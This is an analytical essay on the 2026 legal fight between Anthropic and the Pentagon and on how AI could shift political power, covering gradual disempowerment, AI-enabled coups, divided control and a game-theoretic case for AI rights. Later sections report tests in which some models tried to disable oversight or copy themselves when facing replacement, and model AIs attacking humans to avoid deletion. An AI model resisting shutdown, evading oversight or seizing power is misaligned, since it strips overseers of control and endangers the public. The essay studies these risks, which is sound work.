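American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

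In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and on surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement quoted by Stratechery that today's AI was too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, though such weapons might one day be vital. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

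The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. It also worried about how Anthropic's restrictions would work in practice. Emil Michael, its lead negotiator, said Anthropic had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. After American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, someone at Anthropic discussed the raid with an executive at Palantir, a military contractor. The executive took this as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied objecting to the raid.

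On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable. He publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth ordered the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are all military contractors, so the ban threatened its access to computing power as well as its contract. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

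Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. A day later Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Why Thompson expected a clash

Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery that a conflict like this was bound to come. His argument has four steps.

1. Law depends on someone's ability to enforce it. Nobody can enforce international law on states, so the powerful ones settle what counts as a violation.
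2. A few capabilities change what a state is free to do. The United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.
3. AI may become one of those capabilities. Amodei suggested as much when he compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.
4. A state will not tolerate a private holder of such a capability that claims independence from it.

Thompson concludes that either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei. He says he doesn't want Anthropic destroyed, and he acknowledges that today's models do not rival the American military.

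The first step resembles the views of Hobbes and Austin, and it is more convincing about states than about companies. Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court, whereas Iran had no comparable court. Thompson himself says Anthropic was fortunate that Hegseth's ban on all commerce seemed to exceed his legal powers. Those legal limits would not have helped Anthropic if the law were simply whatever the stronger party wanted.

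The second step is hard to dispute, and the third is a conditional that many people in the industry would accept. The fourth is weaker, because "independence" could mean disobeying the government or merely declining to sell it something. Anthropic declined to sell, but it obeyed the export controls on its models in June. A state can tolerate a supplier that obeys the law but turns down some work, as long as it can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors.

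The company also has not yet faced the choice Thompson described. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that it kept both restrictions, remained shut out of Pentagon work, and listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Thompson can reply that he was describing what happens once AI is as powerful as nuclear weapons. If so, the events of 2026 are weak evidence for or against his argument.

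### Voters, executives and private armies

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the military contractor Anduril, made a separate argument that doesn't depend on how powerful AI is. He asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military, and argued that even reasonable-sounding limits contain policy decisions. If a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defence, someone must decide whether defence includes protecting a ship during an attack on an enemy, or a carrier group off the coast of a country that sees it as a threat. If the supplier decides, voters cannot remove the person making military policy.

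Luckey gives a good reason for a government to refuse such terms, but much less reason to punish a supplier for proposing them, particularly when that government had been using Claude under them.

In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economics writer Noah Smith sides with Thompson, although Smith is a friend of Amodei and dislikes Hegseth's style. Smith argues that a state needs a monopoly on the use of force, because a private militia that could defeat the state could also ignore its laws. Americans may therefore own guns but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working main guns. If AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect, a company that controlled the best system could rule in practice, regardless of the constitution. Smith thinks such a company could only submit to the state or try to overthrow it.

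This is a serious worry about very powerful AI, but it does not fit the dispute well. Anthropic wanted to keep its product out of certain operations, which did not affect the government's own forces or its other suppliers. Any company that built an overwhelmingly powerful system and kept control of it would pose the danger Smith describes, including OpenAI, however accommodating its contract with the Pentagon. Smith's question about why nobody regulates AI agents as weapons also applies to every developer.

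### What the critics leave standing

The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) agrees that Thompson may be right about how powerful governments behave. His first objection is that Thompson slides from predicting this behaviour to accepting it.

Wiblin's objection defeats Thompson's claim that "might makes right", but most of Thompson's practical advice doesn't depend on that claim. He prefers the president and Congress to Amodei because voters elected them, and he wants new laws and stronger oversight to deal with AI surveillance.

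Wiblin also argues that the government's conduct doesn't fit the motive Thompson gives it. Officials who feared privately owned superweapons would have worried about the whole industry, tried to stop China from stealing the designs and asked Congress for new laws. Instead, they singled out one company over a contract and gave its rival a deal. After Wiblin recorded this in March, the executive order of 2 June moved somewhat in the direction he described. But it responded to Claude Mythos, a later model, so it is little evidence of what officials were thinking in February.

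Wiblin disagrees with Luckey and denies that democracy obliges people to work on projects they oppose. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported AI companies restricting military use as said the military should use AI however it wants. The poll has no authority over an elected government, but it makes it harder to argue that the restrictions went against public opinion.

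Dean Ball, whose essay Noahpinion quotes at length, thinks that private firms probably shouldn't set policy limits for the military, and that the military probably shouldn't accept them. But he points out that both the Biden and Trump administrations had accepted them, and argues that the rational response to a change of mind was to cancel the contract and explain why. With the designation, he thinks, the government instead told every company, "do business on our terms, or we will end your business". He regards this as an attack on private property, one of the core principles of the American republic. Smith answers that the state's monopoly on force matters more than law, norms or property in this dispute.

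Ball and Wiblin both accept that the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude, and Wiblin largely accepts that very powerful AI could justify government intervention. Both object to the penalties that went beyond ending the contract. Luckey's argument doesn't justify those penalties, and Smith's would justify them only if Anthropic were close to gaining the kind of power he fears.

### Two statutes and two answers

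Anthropic went to court in March. The Pentagon had made its two designations under different laws, and the law firm Jones Walker explains that challenges under each law go to a different court. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco heard the challenge to one designation and to the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online. The challenge to the other designation went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

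On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking the measures before her while the case continued. The Pentagon could still switch to other suppliers by lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation but agreed to decide the case quickly. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges weighing one company's financial loss against interference with military supply "during an active military conflict".

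The final rulings came on 27 August in San Francisco and 25 September in Washington.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
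| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| When Anthropic should have had a chance to respond | Before the measures took effect | Afterwards was enough |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the government, by two votes to one |

Lin read § 3252 as covering covert sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She found that Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He never explained why milder measures would not work. The rules required a risk assessment from the Pentagon's intelligence chief, but it came from Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on all commerce between military contractors and Anthropic.

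On its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. Lin relied on the timing of the orders, which came the day after Amodei's statement, and on Michael's memo, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for distrust. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without those statements, and Lin held that it had not proved this. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority by ordering agencies to stop using Claude.

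In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that they read § 4713 as concerned with what a supplier does to a product, regardless of the supplier's motive. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks.

According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority noted that such restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing things government users asked for. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude would "fail to engage" when needed. They also held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision, and that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not to punish its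 views on AI policy.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to guard against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not meant it for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

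The two courts can both be right about the statutes, because Congress worded them differently. Their disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile, though it may come partly from what each court was reviewing. Lin had to explain why the government tried to cut Anthropic off from companies whose work had nothing to do with the military, and a contract dispute doesn't explain that well. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower measure, which excluded Claude from the Pentagon's own systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon.

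Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority also saw Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Lin accepted unrebutted evidence that the company cannot see, change or shut down a model once it is on military systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The majority thought Anthropic didn't need access later because it was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". On that view, the company has some de facto power over military operations, which it exercises before delivering the model.

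Testing should reveal some of those refusals, but it may miss those that appear only in unusual situations. Every AI supplier poses this problem to some degree. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, and that the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. The case for singling out Anthropic therefore depends on what the company might choose to train into the model.

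### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

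By early December, the full court had apparently not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects that it will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are little evidence for a forecast. In the other litigation, the government appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

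For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' Pentagon work. Under Lin's judgment, it cannot forbid those contractors from dealing with Anthropic in their other business.

### What a court can make a government do

Lin has no force of her own to make the Pentagon obey. Yet the government appealed her injunction without seeking an emergency stay, and its lawyers later told her that Anthropic's federal contracts were still in place. Hart would expect this where officials accept court orders as binding. Obeying was also fairly easy, since the injunction let the Pentagon buy from someone else.

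Wiblin reports that OpenAI and Microsoft also supported Anthropic's case, although OpenAI had gained a Pentagon contract from the dispute. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Like the favoured group in Weingast's model, these companies had reason to help if they thought they might be next. But supporting a lawsuit is a far smaller sacrifice than the resistance Weingast had in mind, and OpenAI kept its contract.

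Congress gave the Pentagon the power to exclude suppliers and could rewrite the statute to protect those that openly restrict their products, so the government's victory in Washington doesn't show that force prevailed over law. But the judges' reluctance to interfere during a war supports a narrower realist point, that courts give a state more room to act when it says its security is at stake.

Courts also have trouble stopping pressure that nobody announces. Lin noted that the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's boycott by quietly declining to hire contractors that worked with Anthropic. A judge can strike down a public order, but it is much harder to prove why a contractor wasn't hired. Before Lin's injunction, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures, and one partner had replaced Claude on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.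 Anthropic estimates that its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

The Pentagon had other suppliers in 2026, so its compliance is weak evidence of what a government would do in a harder case, where a ruling denied the military something it thought decisive and could get from only one company.

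## What happens to rights when power no longer depends on people?

Judge Lin's injunction worked because Pentagon officials followed it. Rulers respect rights partly because they need people's cooperation, as Hume and Weingast argued in different ways. If AI systems did the work of officials, soldiers and taxpayers, people might have the same legal rights but much less power to defend them.

### Why states listen to their citizens

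*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence states and economies deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also simply by being needed. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent, so businesses have to employ people and sell to them.

States need people for at least three things: paying taxes, enforcing orders and applying the law. A government that depends on taxes gains from an educated and productive population. Its soldiers and police can refuse orders, so it cannot treat their families too badly. Its judges and officials use their own judgment when they apply the law.

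AI could weaken all three restraints without any AI system plotting against anyone. A government might automate its army because a rival is doing so, and its tax office because machines are cheaper. Life could be pleasant at first, with less crime, better services and regular elections. Kulveit and colleagues worry that by then citizens would have lost the means to object if the government stopped serving them. In the worst case, people could not afford land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them.

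Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would solve the economic problem but make the political one more serious, because citizens would rely for their living on a state that no longer depended on them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while machines still needed human help, the people who provided it might gain bargaining power. But higher wages would not prove that people's position was secure. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

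### How good is the comparison with oil?

Some governments already get much of their money from natural resources rather than from their citizens' work. Many countries with valuable resources have stayed poor and badly governed, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI will have a similar effect, because states and companies that earn their money from AI will have little reason to pay for schools, wages or welfare.

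However, oil states differ enormously. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had oil and gas income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s onwards. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine cite, attribute generous welfare in states like Oman to their rulers' fear of revolt.

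Norway is a different kind of exception. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

Scholars disagree about how general the resource curse is. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more autocratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil held back democracy after governments took control of it from foreign companies in the 1970s. If they are right, the effect depends on who collects the income. Income from AI could go to a government, a few companies or many users.

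A hypothetical example shows how these cases are related. Suppose a ruler would gain 30 by taking away people's rights but would also suffer some losses.

| | Lost taxes and output | Risk of revolt or refused orders | Risk of removal by courts or voters | Net gain from repression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that lives on taxes | 40 | 20 | 0 | −30 |
| Oil state with little fear of revolt | 5 | 15 | 0 | 10 |
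| Oil state that fears revolt | 5 | 40 | 0 | −15 |
| AI state with weak institutions | 5 | 2 | 0 | 23 |
| AI state with strong institutions | 5 | 2 | 30 | −7 |

Equatorial Guinea resembles the second row and Oman the third. Drago and Laine doubt that an AI state could follow Oman's path, because surveillance and cheap drones would make revolt much less threatening. They also expect AI to be worse than oil, because AI does not run out and can replace the officials and soldiers an oil state has to employ.

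AI may be better than oil in one respect. Open-weight models, unlike oil fields, can be copied by anyone, and they have trailed the leading models by only months. People who own useful AI could still earn a living with it, provided they can also get enough compute.

Norway's path is the hopeful one, and pensioners in rich democracies are some evidence for it. Most of them no longer work or serve in the army, yet they keep their rights and receive large payments because they vote. But younger people also have reasons to protect them, since they have parents and expect to grow old. And the 30 in the last row of the table depends on officials who will enforce a court's ruling or an election result against the ruler. If AI systems that obey only the ruler replace those officials, the 30 disappears too.

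Ancient warfare offers some evidence that rights and equality depend on how many people a state needs. Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* describes research by MacInnes and colleagues on ancient armies. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and economic inequality fell as infantry replaced chariots. An army of machines could reverse that change. Drago and Laine accept that a state's incentives do not settle what a society will do, because cultures and governments change slowly, but they expect incentives to prevail over time.

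### How a small group could seize power

People could also lose influence suddenly. Someone who wants to overthrow a government normally needs many people to help or at least stand aside. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle for a head of government, a military commander or the head of an AI company.

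| What makes a coup easier | How it gets round existing checks | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers loyal to one leader | They replace officials and soldiers who might refuse | Systems that obey the law and will not help anyone seize power illegally |
| Loyalties hidden in a model | A government could buy systems that secretly serve someone else | Independent audits of how developers train models |
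| Sole access to the strongest AI | One group could plan, persuade and hack better than everyone who might stop it | Several institutions share access and know what the systems can do |

An elected leader could take the first route without any dramatic act. He might automate one agency after another, each time with a plausible argument about cost, until the people who could have resisted an illegal order no longer worked there.

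Someone has to train an AI soldier to refuse unlawful orders, so the first safeguard raises the same problem as the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, in which the D.C. Circuit counted Claude's trained refusals as manipulation. A company that chooses which orders its systems refuse gains the power over the army that worried Luckey, but the safeguard will not stop a defence secretary who makes that choice himself. Congress could specify by law which orders the systems must refuse and have outside auditors test whether they do, so that neither the company nor the secretary would decide alone.

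### Who controls the controls?

A security-first policy has a serious problem, because someone planning a coup would want the same powers it relies on to license training runs and switch off systems that break the rules. They could shut down their opponents' AI and keep their own running, while claiming to act for safety. Even measures against coups could serve this purpose. A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised the possibility that leaders worried about AI-enabled coups would install their own allies to supervise the laboratories.

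A government can keep dangerous equipment in one place while dividing authority over it. Suppose five bodies supervise it. Each has a 10 per cent chance of falling under a plotter's control and, separately, a 10 per cent chance of failing to act in a real emergency.

| Who must approve the use of the controls | Chance that a plotter can use them | Chance that they fail in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
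| A single body | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring approval from three of the five bodies reduces both dangers, but only if the bodies are independent. If one leader appoints all five, a plotter who gains control of that leader may control them all, and the risk returns to about 10 per cent.

Drago and Laine would go further and spread AI itself widely, because people would have no recourse if a single actor controlled it and became corrupt. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) also proposes dividing power. It treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses, with checks and balances among all four. The proposal covers only liberal democracies with market economies, which already have ways of dividing power.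 It therefore leaves out China and offers little help to a democracy that has lost its independent courts.

Dispersed control is also dangerous, because rival forces could fight each other and more groups could misuse powerful AI. The risk of misuse could push governments towards the preventive policing that Bostrom describes. Sharing access among a legislature, the courts and a few competing companies is much safer than releasing everything to the public, but it would do less for ordinary people, who would still have to trust those institutions.

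### Trading with AI systems instead of fighting them

So far people have remained in charge of the AI, even if only a few of them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that if AI systems pursued their own goals and were strong enough to resist, current law would push people and AI systems towards war. An AI system is property, so its owner may delete or retrain it at will, and the police would help. A system pursuing its own goals therefore has reason to strike first, and people who expect this have reason to do the same. In earlier tests, some versions of Claude and GPT-4 that learned of plans to replace them tried to disable their oversight or copy themselves elsewhere.

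Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players. An attack means trying to disempower the other side permanently.

| AIs | Humans | Payoff to AIs | Payoff to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attack | Leave AIs alone | 5,000 | 0 |
| Leave humans alone | Attack | 0 | 5,000 |
| Leave humans alone | Leave AIs alone | 3,000 | 3,000 |

People and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. Threatening the AIs with punishment does not help, since they already expect people to destroy them if possible.

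A right not to be deleted might seem to help more, because it would make life under human control better for AIs, though their owners would gain less. Suppose people still made AIs work for them but treated them well enough to raise the AIs' payoff from 0 to 1,500, which would lower people's payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. AIs would then do better by obeying than by attacking, which would give them only 1,000, and people would still prefer this arrangement to leaving AIs alone.

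That peace is fragile. People must give up more than 1,000 to stop the AIs from attacking, but less than 2,000, because otherwise they would rather leave the AIs alone. If a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the upper limit falls to 999, which is below the minimum, so no amount works. The promise is also hard to believe, because people lose by keeping it and could repeal the law later. If people expect AIs to grow stronger, they also have a reason to attack while they can, as the declining state did in Fearon's account of war.

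Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach no victim would be left to sue. But courts could enforce millions of small bargains, such as people providing computing power in return for a cancer treatment. Each bargain would leave both sides better off, and an attack would end all future trade.

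Let *V* be the value of that trade to each side. Peace is then worth 3,000 + *V*, while attacking a peaceful partner still brings 5,000. Neither side gains by breaking the peace if *V* is at least 2,000. But a side that expects an attack would still do better to attack, so trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If *p* is the chance that the other side stays peaceful, peace is the better bet when

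*p*(3,000 + *V*) ≥ 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ 1,000 / (*V* − 1,000).

| Value of future trade to each side | Confidence needed in the other side |
|---|---|
| 0 | No level is enough |
| 2,000 | 100% |
| 3,000 | 50% |
| 11,000 | 10% |

Trade can thus make peace much easier, though these values of *V* are only illustrations. The result also depends on how patient each side is. Trade that brings 100 a year is worth 2,000 to a side that values each year at 95 per cent of the one before, and 10,000 to a side that values it at 99 per cent.

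### When people have little left to sell

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power. People can switch off weak systems, while the strongest might be able to overpower humanity at little risk and need nothing from it. With AIs in between, each side has something to fear from a war. The argument requires these AIs to respond to incentives, but not to be kind.

Salib and Goldstein expect this middle period to last a long time because comparative advantage can keep people useful even if AI does everything better. Suppose an AI system does research worth $1,000 an hour, and a safety inspection would take the system one hour and a person ten. The system gains by paying the person less than $1,000 to do the inspection while it continues its research.

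This argument has limits. If running another copy of itself for an hour cost the AI $5, it would pay a person no more than that for the inspection. And even if trade with people stays profitable, the AI might value their land and energy more than the trade. As AIs get stronger, an attack becomes more attractive to them while people have less to offer. If an attack became worth 9,000 to the AIs, for example, they would prefer peace only if trade were worth 6,000 or more to them.

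Property rights could also speed up the decline that Kulveit and colleagues fear. AIs that own what they earn could buy land, fund political campaigns and hire lawyers, all peacefully and legally. People might avoid a war and still end up with little influence. Salib and Goldstein do not claim these rights are enough by themselves. They think the rights would also make it possible to impose legal duties on AIs, since an AI with property has something to lose.

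### Would AIs respect norms without being forced to?

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, is more optimistic about AIs that become stronger than people. He argues that hurting others is usually a poor way to get ahead, because societies have evolved norms that punish it. He also thinks culture shapes human behaviour more than inborn kindness does, so AIs that develop within human institutions could learn to respect those institutions too.

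Barnett adds a reason why strong AIs might protect weaker beings. People have norms against harming the elderly partly because they expect to be old themselves. Today's most capable AI will also fall behind its successors, so it may have reason to support a norm against harming less capable agents, which would also protect people.

Critics reply that most people follow norms out of feeling rather than calculation. They care deeply about the good opinion of those they respect, and they feel that cheating is wrong even when nobody would find out. A norm can survive a few people without such feelings because everyone else will punish them, even when doing so leaves the punishers worse off, as players did in Fehr and Gächter's experiments. If nearly all AIs lacked those feelings, a rule would last only if hard power enforced it against everyone, including the enforcers. A large group of AIs could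 also agree to replace the rule with one that suited them better.

Barnett's comparison with old age is weakest on this last point. If AIs feared their successors, they could agree to protect older AIs but not people, as human societies have often protected their own members and mistreated outsiders. An AI that expected no stronger successor would not need the norm. Training on human culture does not guarantee good conduct either, since the AI agents that broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026 had learned from human writing.

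Barnett could still be right if AIs come to value norms for their own sake, or if many AIs of similar strength restrain one another and have reason to include people in that arrangement. The first depends on how developers train AIs, and the second on no single system gaining a decisive advantage. People can influence both much more easily while they are still strong enough to enforce limits.
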